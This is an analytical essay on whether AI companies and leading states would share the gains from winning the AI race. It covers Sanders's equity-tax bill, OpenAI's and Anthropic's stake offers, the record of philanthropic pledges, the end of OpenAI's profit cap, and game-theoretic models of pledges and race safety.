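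Sanders released the text of his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the biggest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money would go to dividends for the public, housing and other needs. McNeal gives the fund's estimated value as $7 trillion. A 5% payout in the first year would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American.

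The bill would also transfer power to the government. 杨's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金*, a Chinese-language account of a Bloomberg report, says the bill would apply to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million. The government would hold voting shares, have equal representation on each company's board, and be able to block decisions that harmed the public. Sanders said a handful of oligarchs would then no longer control the future of AI. He had not discussed the bill with the administration, though he thought it could win support from both parties.

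On 2 July news broke that OpenAI had offered the government a stake in the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) describes the talks as early and taking place amid rising political pressure. Sam Altman had argued that a financial stake was the best way for the public to share in AI's success. Free Press Journal puts the stake at between 1% and 5%. According to Moon, Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% as well. If they did, OpenAI would have the same protection against competitors that the oil companies had in Venezuela.

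None of this had produced a public stake by the autumn. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had "begun sketching plans" to share their wealth. Sanders's bill had not become law when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and all seven buyers in the accompanying private sale were technology companies.

### Anthropic's fund

On 18 October Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds its 5% gift of shares. This is the most concrete of the offers, but the shares have not left the company.

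Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the registration statement that Anthropic filed eight days later. The filing puts the contribution at 846,840,960 shares, or 5% of all shares as of 30 June, counting those that staff and others had rights to receive. At the November offer price of $83, the contributed shares were worth about $70 billion. That is close to the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has contracted to pay in the year from the end of September, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Those payments are part of some $900 billion in longer-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

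The announcement made the 5% "subject to stockholder approval". The filing describes the shares as already contributed and doesn't mention a vote. Token Runner could not confirm whether one took place.

The board may add up to 2% after each 50% rise in the share price, starting from the offer price, so the first three thresholds are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. A threshold is met only if the closing price was above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and averaged above it over the last ten days.

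Zinner reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so they needed to rise another 40% to reach the first threshold. Since Anthropic's shares began trading only in November, they can't meet the 90-day test before April 2027, and even then the board could choose to add nothing.

Anthropic compares the fund to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public instead. The comparison is only partly right, because an executive whose contract promises shares at a certain price can usually insist on getting them, while the public has no such right to the extra 2%.

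The fund is also a company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form over a US tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. A charity has to use its assets for charitable purposes, which might make it hard to send cash to everyone in a town where AI had eliminated jobs. But that restriction would also stop a later board from changing its mind. Until Anthropic approves a governance structure for the fund, its ordinary board decides what the fund pays out, and the fund can give the shares away or sell them.

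The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of that board's seven directors, so not all of them answer to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they have no personal reason to keep the money in the company. The trustees choose their own successors, and the public has no vote on the trustees or the payments.

The fund holds Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. According to the registration statement, these shares generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells or transfers them to an unrelated party. A charity that received some could therefore gain a small share of the vote, but the founders would keep 50.1% however large the gift was.

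Who pays for the gift depends on when the fund gives the shares away. Nobody loses anything until then, but afterwards every other shareholder owns a slightly smaller part of the company. These shareholders include Amazon and Google, which hold 14.6% and 13.4% according to Zinner. People who bought shares in November could read about the fund first and may have paid a little less because of it. If so, much of the cost fell on the earlier owners, including the founders and staff.

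### Offers and demands compared

The offers differ from the main demand in almost every respect:

| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's reported offer | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 50% of the stock | 1% to 5% | 5%, possibly more later |
| Power given up | Voting shares, half the board, a veto over harmful decisions | Described as a financial stake | None while the fund holds the shares |
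| Who controls the shares | An independent public commission | US government | Anthropic's board |
| Who benefits | People in the United States | People in the United States | Not yet decided |

If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $700 billion. At the same 5% annual payout, that stake would provide about $100 a year for each American, instead of the $1,000 from a half stake. Anthropic's fund alone could pay out $3.5 billion a year, which is about $10 for each American or about 44 cents for each person in the world. If the money went only to a million people who had lost their jobs, each would get $3,500 a year.

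The difference in size is easier to close than the difference in power. A government could bargain a company up from 5%, as oil-producing countries bargained their share up to half and beyond. But Sanders is asking for power, which neither company has offered. The oil companies also offered money while keeping control of output and prices, and the governments eventually took both the money and the control.

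Sanders's stake would be the hardest for a company to reverse, since the company would need a new law and would have lost half its board. OpenAI would also give up control of any shares it donated to the government, though a later administration could sell them or spend the money on something else. Anthropic can still decide where every dollar of its fund goes, which makes the fund less dependable for the public. But a company may have good reasons not to hand shares to an administration it distrusts. Axios noted in June that Anthropic was in an unresolved dispute with the Pentagon.

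### Public spirit or insurance

The companies say they are sharing because AI could seriously harm people's jobs. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing the effects on workers, and says the pace of progress may call for "bolder approaches". By this reasoning, the fund is part of a public benefit corporation's purpose.

Some of the evidence supports this. OpenAI was reportedly discussing donated shares long before Sanders wrote his bill. Anthropic matches shares its employees pledge to donate, which cost it $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses according to Token Runner. The founders had also made their personal pledges by then. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company's estimate that these commitments and the fund together cover roughly 20% of its shares. Only the fund's 5% was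 new in October.

The critics see the same offers as insurance for the companies. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. In *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, Rao (2026) presents the fund as AI companies' latest attempt to head off trouble while the public was turning against the technology.

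The insurance explanation fits OpenAI's offer better than Anthropic's. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money if it regulated the company harshly or let a Chinese rival take its customers. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict between owning and regulating. It is a problem for the public but an advantage for the company. Anthropic's fund gives the government no stake, so it can protect the company only by improving its reputation.

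A 5% gift looks expensive as protection against Sanders's bill alone. The bill would take half of the stock, so the gift can't pay for itself unless the bill has more than a 10% chance of passing. The chance was probably lower, since Sanders's allies did not control Congress in June. But a company also has to worry about milder taxes, licensing rules and being refused permission to build, and goodwill could help with all of them. The gift also costs less if the company keeps the shares until it needs to give them away.

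The timing of the announcements is weak evidence that the companies feared a backlash. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company would have reason to announce a gift before its offering whether it feared a backlash or simply wanted to give. Before the sale it has fewer shareholders to persuade, and those who buy afterwards can't complain that the gift surprised them.

Writing from the political right, Bolt (2026) objects in *Anthropic's Job Is to Build Better AI* that furthering the public good isn't the company's job. A company that shares to protect itself can answer that the gift may be good for shareholders. One that shares out of concern for others has to rely on its status as a public benefit corporation, which requires it to balance investors' interests against those of everyone its conduct affects.

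Neither company had decisively won when it made its offer. Each still had strong competitors, needed investors' money, and faced politicians in both parties who wanted part of its stock. The offers therefore show how AI companies behave under strong political pressure, but they are weak evidence of how a company would behave without it.

Anthropic's first large payments will be better evidence of its motives than its announcement. The fund might, for example, help workers displaced by AI, but that could be meant either to meet their needs or to protect the company, since they may also be voters with a grievance against it. People in a poor country can't vote for a senator who wants half the stock, so a large payment to them would be harder to explain as a way to protect the company.

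## Whether promises to give survive success

Anthropic's founders say they will give away most of their fortunes, and nobody can force them to. They will keep the promise only if they still want to after becoming far richer than when they made it. No AI founder has yet been through this, but many billionaires have made similar promises and had years to keep them. OpenAI has also had to decide what to do about an old promise that had become expensive.

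### The Giving Pledge after 15 years

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. The promise has no legal force, and the organisers don't track who has kept it.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive American think tank, traced the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, *The Giving Pledge at 15*, 2025). Fourteen had died, 11 were no longer billionaires, and 32 still were. Those 32 together held $908 billion, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation, and only three had become poorer. On average they had given away 17.8% of their wealth, and just one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half.

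Signers who have died are a better test, because they have no time left to catch up. Of the 22 Americans in this group, including some who signed after 2010, eight gave away at least half. The average share given was 43%, though lawyers are still settling some of the estates. Only Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune while alive.

The figures for living signers somewhat understate their giving. The 17.8% average covers only people who are still billionaires, and seven of the 11 who dropped out of that group did so largely by giving money away. The method also understates early giving, because it divides a person's gifts by those gifts plus their current wealth, and counts each gift at its value on the day it was made. Suppose someone with $2 billion gave half of it away in 2010 and the other half then grew by 283%. They would have $3.83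 billion today, and their giving would be calculated as 21%.

The published figures imply that the 32 signers were worth about $237 billion in 2010 and have given roughly $197 billion over their lifetimes, some of it before they signed. That is most of what they had when they signed, but less than a fifth of what they would have now if they had given nothing. The pledge's founders gave more than half of the $206 billion that came from all the original signers, with about $58 billion from Gates and French Gates and about $55 billion from Buffett.

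So the typical signer's giving hasn't kept up with their wealth. One of the authors, Chuck Collins, doesn't blame the billionaires. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), he says their wealth is growing faster than they give it away. An AI leader could face an extreme version of this problem. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan signed in 2010, and their wealth has since grown more than fortyfold. After such growth, even a couple who fully meant to give half would have to find good uses for more than forty times as much money as they first expected to give.

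### Money that has left the donor but not the family

About $164 billion of the $206 billion went to private foundations, mostly ones that the donors or their relatives control. Donors can't take this money back for personal use, but the family can decide who gets it and how quickly, as long as the foundation pays out the legal minimum of roughly 5% a year. In 2023 the living signers' foundations held $120 billion and paid out a median of 9.2%. If a foundation earned 7% a year on its investments and paid out 9.2%, it would shrink by about 2% a year and take some 30 years to halve. If it paid out only the legal minimum, it would keep growing.

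The public also pays for part of these gifts. Collins and colleagues calculate that the living signers would have to give another $367 billion to reach half, and the US Treasury could lose as much as $272 billion in taxes if they did. As with Aramco's equal split, a donor can hand over much more money than they give up.

The Giving Pledge organisation called the review misleading. It complained that the researchers had used incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations, according to *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025). The first complaint is fair, as the researchers admit. Donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later, don't have to name their donors. The second looks wrong, because the review counts the Arnolds as having kept the pledge even though they gave mostly to their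 own foundation.

Signing the Giving Pledge doesn't seem to be necessary, either. George Soros never signed, yet Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that he has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett. An AI leader that made no pledge could likewise share its gains. But Soros is probably unusual. Only about one in seven American billionaires signed in 2010, and there would have been little reason to start the pledge if most of the others had given as he did.

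### Dividing money with a stranger

Billionaires are unusual people. To study how generous people in general are when nothing forces them to share, economists use the *dictator game*. The experimenter gives one person some money, often about $10, and lets them hand any part of it to an anonymous stranger, who has no say.

In 2011 the legal scholar Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred papers on the game. On average people gave away about 28% of the money. Roughly 36% gave nothing, 17% split it equally, and 5% gave everything. Most people therefore shared something, even though the stranger could neither reward nor punish them. If an AI leader gave at the same average rate, the firm in the worked example, with a profit of $5 trillion, would give away $1.4 trillion a year instead of the $488 billion it would owe under the Windfall Clause.

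The generosity people show in experiments probably doesn't carry over to the founders of a winning AI company, because people become much less generous when they think the money is theirs. In 2002 Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren ran a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another, and made some participants first earn the money by answering exam questions. Fewer than one in five gave nothing when the money was a windfall, but at least 70% gave nothing when they had earned it. When the researchers also made sure they couldn't tell who had given what, about 95% gave nothing. The founders would almost certainly think that they had earned their money.

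Generosity also drops when the rules allow people to take. In a 2007 experiment by the economist John List, about 70% of participants gave something when they could only give. When they could also take a dollar from the stranger, about 35% gave, and when they could take five dollars, only about 10% did. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, Zhang and Ortmann's 2014 reanalysis of Engel's pooled data found a significant effect of this kind where Engel had found none, and confirmed most of his other results. People may give partly to avoid making the meanest choice available, so a leader that could seize other people's resources might feel generous just for not taking them.

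All of these results come from experiments with very small sums. A student who gives away $3 gets to feel like a decent person, and giving away $3 billion brings much the same feeling but costs far more. But a student with $10 may have real uses for all of it, whereas a trillionaire doesn't have real uses for a whole fortune. The experiments can't settle which of these effects is larger, so they are better evidence that generosity depends on how people see the money than of how much a winner would share.

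### How OpenAI's cap disappeared

In 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit that needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and said it expected lower caps for later investors (OpenAI, 2019, *OpenAI LP*). Someone who invested $10 million could take out up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own the rest.

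OpenAI's pledge was an early one, and potentially much larger than the Windfall Clause. OpenAI expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude" more than it would owe investors and staff. But the announcement said that OpenAI "may update our implementation as the world changes". The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan asked in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020) what would stop the limit on returns from rising from 100 times to 1,000.

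For a while it seemed that OpenAI's profit cap might loosen gradually. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would pass 1,000 times in 13 years.

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap instead. Investors, staff and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, all hold ordinary shares with no upper limit on returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's $130 billion stake at 26% of the company. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It still appoints the company's directors and can replace them.

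OpenAI's main reason for dropping the cap was that it needed to raise capital and to attract and keep staff, and was competing for both with companies that had no cap. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, points out that the public also benefits because the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Taylor announces that the nonprofit will start with $25 billion for health research and for protection against AI's risks. Under the cap, it might have waited many years to receive any money.

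How good the exchange was for the nonprofit depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose that the caps had entitled investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. This figure is invented, since OpenAI negotiated the caps separately with each investor:

| Total value of the company to its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
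| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The nonprofit is better off with shares until the company is worth about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the cap would have given it more, and the difference is largest if OpenAI succeeds on the scale the cap was meant for. The warrant would narrow the gap, but OpenAI says only that it could bring "significant additional equity".

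In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and others signed an open letter that objected to the restructuring and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. The attorneys general could intervene because a charity's assets legally have to serve its charitable purpose. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part in May after talking to them. Taylor acknowledges that the talks led to several changes and thinks OpenAI is better for them. The law therefore preserved the nonprofit's control and probably helped it get a large stake, but OpenAI still removed the cap.

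Nobody at OpenAI need have become greedier for this to happen. If rivals offer investors and engineers unlimited gains, a company with a cap may lose the race and have nothing to share. But OpenAI removed the cap at about the time it might have started to cost investors money. A company worth $500 billion is worth a hundred times as much as one worth $5 billion, so by 2025 the earliest investors could plausibly have been approaching the limit, depending on how far later share sales had diluted them. OpenAI had made this promise in advance and in legal documents, so its removal is a warning about early pledges as much as about good intentions.

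### Giving away money and keeping the votes

The pledge by Anthropic's founders leaves them more freedom than OpenAI's cap did. At November's share-offering price, giving away the promised 80% would leave the seven of them an average of about $4 billion each, so they would hardly notice the difference in how they live.

They would also keep their majority of the votes on most shareholder matters. Donating ordinary shares usually reduces a founder's votes, but this majority comes from a single special share, which the founders hold through a company they own together. The special share gives them votes but no right to money, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). On the terms Sataua describes, a founder who gave away 80% would still have ten times the ordinary shares needed to keep a say in those votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders largely to run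 Anthropic indefinitely, and notes that they and employees can together overrule the trust that appoints most of the board.

This makes the founders more likely to keep their promise, since one of the best reasons for a founder to hold on to shares doesn't apply to them. It also means that outsiders would learn little from a kept promise about whether the founders would ever share power.

The pledge has no deadline and names no recipients. Canelakes reports that the founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, so nobody can fairly judge them before late 2027. Even then, a founder could move shares into a donor-advised fund, which doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year, and count the promise as kept while charities waited. That would still be a meaningful step, because the founder could no longer take the money back, whereas today the pledge is revocable.

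### Covid vaccines and the rich countries

Governments faced a similar test during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, the World Health Organization and two vaccine partnerships set up COVAX to buy doses for the whole world and share them fairly. Rich countries had a selfish reason to join, because COVAX would insure them against backing the wrong vaccine. Supporters of early AI pledges make much the same argument.

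COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about 900 million. Rich countries had paid into it, but they had also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often for several times what they needed, in case some vaccines failed. When most of the leading vaccines worked, those countries were first in line for doses. COVAX had also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most exports in the spring of 2021 when its own cases surged.

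Rich countries started giving doses away when they had some to spare. In March 2021 the United States lent Mexico and Canada about four million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which American regulators hadn't authorised. France sent its first donation through COVAX in April. By late May about half of American adults were fully vaccinated, and in June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, promised a billion doses over the following year. Many donations came too late to be useful. UNICEF reported that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mainly because they were close to expiring.

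The United States also bought 500 million Pfizer doses specifically for poorer countries, so surplus doesn't explain everything. But the US announced that purchase in June, when any American adult who wanted a vaccine could already get one. Governments had strong moral reasons to share earlier, and a selfish one, because new variants could travel back to them. They could easily have afforded it, but for the first few months they had no spare doses, and no leader wanted to tell voters to wait while foreigners went first.

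An AI leader may share along the same lines. Computing power is scarce, and a government that could use all of its chips at home will be slow to lend them abroad. But it loses little by giving away last year's model once a better one has replaced it. An old model, unlike an expired vaccine, could still be very valuable to people who have nothing.

### What makes people deliver

A surplus helps explain when giving starts, but not how much people give. Rich countries shared vaccines once they had more than they needed, but most of the Giving Pledge's signers fell behind on their pledges even though they had far more than they needed all along.

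Deadlines help more if they come often. In 2006 Buffett set aside shares worth $36 billion, and every year he gave the Gates Foundation 5% of the remaining shares. Each year the foundation also had to spend the amount of his previous gift on top of its legal minimum, so the money couldn't pile up. Because the shares rose in value, the foundation had received $48 billion by the time he stopped. A single distant deadline is easier to miss. John (2026) reports in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* that Bezos has spent about a quarter of the $10 billion he promised for his Earth Fund, with four years to go. To finish on time, the fund would have to spend nearly $2 billion a year.

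Of these promises, only OpenAI's had much outside enforcement, and it made a difference. Without the two attorneys general, OpenAI's nonprofit might have lost control of the company. Nobody could order a rich country to hand over its doses to COVAX, and nobody can sue a billionaire's estate for breaking the Giving Pledge. Even where enforcement exists, it protects only what the law recognises. The attorneys general had to make sure that the charity got a fair deal, not that OpenAI kept its original promise.

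A promise to give is safest once the giver no longer holds the money. Feeney could not take back the $8 billion he had already given away, but Buffett changed his mind about money he still held. *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026) describes him distancing himself from Gates, and *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he will send the rest of his fortune to foundations his family runs. That money should still reach charities, but the Gates Foundation, which had reason to count on it, will keep only what he had already given.

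## How far later motives can replace an early pledge

A promise to share the gains helps people during the race as well as after it, because people who know they won't lose everything have less to fear from losing. A later motive to share can provide the benefit during the race only if people expect the winner to act on it, and the size of that benefit depends on how sure they are.

### Insurance against losing

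In its March 2026 paper on early agreements, Forethought gives an example in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

Both countries value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase adds the same satisfaction. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units gives a satisfaction of 4 and a single unit gives 0. The gamble gives even odds of either, so its average satisfaction is 2, the same as from a guaranteed 100 units. If the two countries agree beforehand to split everything evenly, each is certain to get 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

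*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument with longer odds. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. On Forethought's scale, the guarantee is worth 2,000 units and the 20% chance is worth about 6.

The room for a deal shrinks as one country pulls ahead:

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left over to divide |
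|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |
| Certain | 10,000 | 1 | Nothing |

An even split suits both countries until one of them has about a 92% chance of winning. Once the United States is certain to win, it would want all 10,000 units, and China would have nothing to offer in exchange for a share.

Waiting reduces the amount left over on average, even if nobody knows which way the odds will move. If the odds are even today and next year's news will make one country or the other a 90% favourite, the amount will fall from 9,800 to about 6,000 either way. The country that is ahead has some reason to hold out for better terms, but Forethought points out that the other country can offer those terms now.

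A country that leads in AI can still be vulnerable to its rivals, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American development slows. To avoid war, the United States accepts monitoring and perhaps gives China its previous generation of models or a share of its growth. This late deal is possible only because China can still do serious harm.

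### What an uncertain gift is worth

In its example, Forethought assumes that a winner without a deal keeps everything. The example can be extended to a winner that might give the loser 5%, though the figures that follow are not in Forethought's paper.

If the gift is certain, the winner ends up with 9,500 units and the loser with 500. Before the race, each country values that prospect at about 2,180 units, compared with 100 if the winner shares nothing. If the gift is 50% likely, the value is about 470.

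Reliability matters this much because the worst outcome has the largest effect on the calculation. On a logarithmic scale, falling from 500 units to 1 is about twice as large a loss as falling from 10,000 to 500. Each extra ten percentage points of reliability raises the value of the whole gamble by about 36%. Making the gift bigger helps much less. A 50% chance that the winner will split everything evenly is worth only about 710 units, roughly the same as a guaranteed gift of 0.5%.

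The same arithmetic applies to pledges, since a signatory might not pay. A pledge to split everything evenly is better than a certain 5% gift only if the pledge has more than a 79% chance of being kept. If the 5% gift is only 50% likely, the pledge needs more than a 39% chance. So a large, unenforceable pledge may be worth less than a modest but reliable gift. But the evidence from billionaires, wartime allies and vaccine donors gives little reason to count on such a gift.

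All of this depends heavily on how much the two countries dislike risk. The same four prospects look quite different if satisfaction grows with the square root of resources, or in direct proportion to them:

| What happens after the race | Logarithmic | Square root | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps everything | 100 | 2,550 | 5,000 |
| 5% gift, 50% likely | 470 | 3,050 | 5,000 |
| 5% gift, certain | 2,180 | 3,590 | 5,000 |
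| Even split, certain | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A country that values resources in proportion to their amount gains nothing from insurance, so neither a pledge nor a reliable gift improves its prospects. If value grows with the square root of resources, an even split roughly doubles the value of the gamble, whereas it multiplies it by fifty if value is logarithmic. The result also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept its original 10 units instead of falling to 1, the logarithmic gamble without sharing would be worth about 320 instead of 100.

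Nobody knows which column describes a real government or a real founder. The logarithmic column seems reasonable for a country that mostly wants to survive and be comfortable, but it may not fit founders whose desires are open-ended.

### Six jobs for a promise to share

Insurance is only one of the things that people want from an early pledge. Later motives can do some of these jobs better than others:

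| | Early pledge | Later motive |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Can be large, because it is cheap to promise | Whatever the winner's fears or values support |
| Reliability | Depends on enforcement | Depends on the threat or the sympathy lasting |
| Recipients | Can include people with no leverage | Mostly people who can hurt the winner, or whom it happens to care about |
| Timing | Can follow a fixed schedule | Starts when the winner feels pressure or has a surplus |
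| Transfer of power | Possible before anyone dominates | Rare |
| Easing the race | Possible, if rivals believe it | Possible only if rivals expect the gift |

The advantage of a pledge is clearest for recipients. A signatory that doesn't know whether it will win can promise money to the whole world, including people who could never threaten it, at little expected cost.

Sharing that depends on later motives can come late. America's largest-scale giving to Europe began almost three years after World War II ended, and many donated vaccines arrived too late to use. But pledges can be slow too, so the difference in timing is smaller than it looks. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative terms, a company could become extremely rich before it owed much.

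An early pledge could add the most when it covers power, because power helps its recipients protect everything else they were promised. The Baruch Plan suggests how hard it is to get a leader to hand over power once it has a monopoly. Still, no major AI company or state has made an early pledge to share power, so the advantage is so far theoretical.

### Whether sharing the prize slows the race

Companies may cut corners on safety to avoid coming second. If the winner has to share, coming second is less bad, so the companies can be more careful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, work out when this happens.

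In their model, each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the chance that the world avoids a disaster, which would leave every company with nothing. Each company also dislikes a rival's victory, but less than it dislikes a disaster.

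Suppose that the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, and that a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. The second company could overtake by setting its safety slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. The leader has to lower its own safety to 0.4 to make overtaking unattractive. At that level the second company does equally well either way, because staying behind gives it half the value of a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, and overtaking gives it the full value of a 20% chance.

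Now suppose that every company has pledged half of its winnings to good causes, and that each values a donated dollar at 80 cents whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.9 instead of 1, and losing is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5. The second company has less to gain from overtaking, so it is content to stay behind even if the leader raises its safety to 0.72. The leader is also better off, because a 72% chance at 90% of the prize is worth more than a 40% chance at all of it.

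Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain from such a clause, especially when the race is dangerous. They also find that the clause is often easier to agree on after companies know one another's capabilities than before, provided nobody has won yet. But if the leader is so far ahead that it can be completely safe and still win, it only loses by signing. It is then in much the same position as an uncommitted leader that no longer fears anyone.

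Expecting the winner to donate could also slow the race, but less than a signed pledge would. If the companies in the example thought the winner was only 50% likely to donate half its prize, safety would be about 0.51 instead of 0.72. Even 0.51 may be too high, because a winner in the model values a dollar it keeps more than a dollar it donates, so its rivals would need some other reason to expect the donation.

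Two more recent models suggest that the winner has to share a lot. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the risk cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Only the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's remains.

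Tan then calculates how large the loser's share must be for both players to wait until deployment is worthwhile for them jointly. Suppose that deployment costs 1 and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost each player 10, the loser needs a third of the prize. If it would cost each of them 100, the loser needs about 48%, and the figure approaches half as the damage grows. A 5% share, which worked well as insurance, would do very little to delay deployment, because it would raise the value at which players deploy by only about 11%.

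Tan's result depends on the assumption that a rival would otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system. A player that could prevent the catastrophe by waiting would have a much better reason to wait.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the main scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, they spend 50% of it this way and get through the most dangerous period in 18 months. A rule binding all three would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Competition for the prize explains much of the difference, though less if the assumed danger is lower.

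The winner's prize in that scenario is half of everything at stake for the three companies. When Gan reduces it to a quarter, the companies spend only about 8% of their computing power on capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. The companies could reduce the prize to that level by agreeing to pool half of it and divide the pool equally. Promising to slow down would work less well, because each company would gain by speeding up again. If one slowed down almost completely, the other two would still spend 35% of their computing power on capabilities.

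Current agreements do not change this incentive. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed and argues that each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

Some experimental evidence supports worrying about whoever is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged in a laboratory race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. According to Tan, better monitoring might make this worse near the finish, because a player who saw that its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system. A promise to share could prevent this if the loser believed it during the race, but generosity discovered afterwards would come too late.

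### When donations become part of the prize

A badly designed pledge could intensify the AI race. The post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the donated money would in practice go wherever the winning company's chief executive wanted. A founder who owns 10% of a company can normally spend 10% of its profits. If the company had to donate half its profits, the founder would have only 5% to spend personally but might direct another 50% to causes they favour. Many founders would prefer that, and would hate to see a political opponent gain the same control.

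This objection is to Bova and colleagues' assumption that a company values the winner's donations equally whether it wins or loses. Suppose instead that a founder values a donated dollar as much as a dollar of profit when choosing the causes, but at only 20 cents when a rival chooses them. Winning is then worth 1 and losing is worth 0.35. In the example above, safety falls to about 0.31, lower than the 0.4 it would be with no pledge.

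The post's remedy is to name the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every company. Equal cash payments to everyone in the world would qualify but, according to the post, might be hard to arrange. One commenter replied that the full Windfall Clause report already proposes paying the money to a trust outside the developer's control. The post's author answered that no company seemed to have set one up, and that management would have much discretion over the trust's design.

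This problem is worse with later giving, because an uncommitted leader chooses all of its recipients. A founder who believes that the winner will spend trillions on its own vision of a good world may race harder, however generous that vision is. The expectation of later gifts can calm a race only if rivals would value those gifts.

### Holding a dominant winner to its word

A promise between states may be no more dependable than a later motive. No court can make a dominant country keep its promise, and because of the power shift Patell and Guest describe, a country that fears penalties today may not fear them after it has won. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals, as the United States did with its atomic promises to Britain.

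One answer is to stop anyone from becoming dominant. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow at the same pace, each watching for small breaches and retaliating against them. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single breach is big enough to decide the contest. Its weakness is that a country might be able to build the decisive technology in secret.

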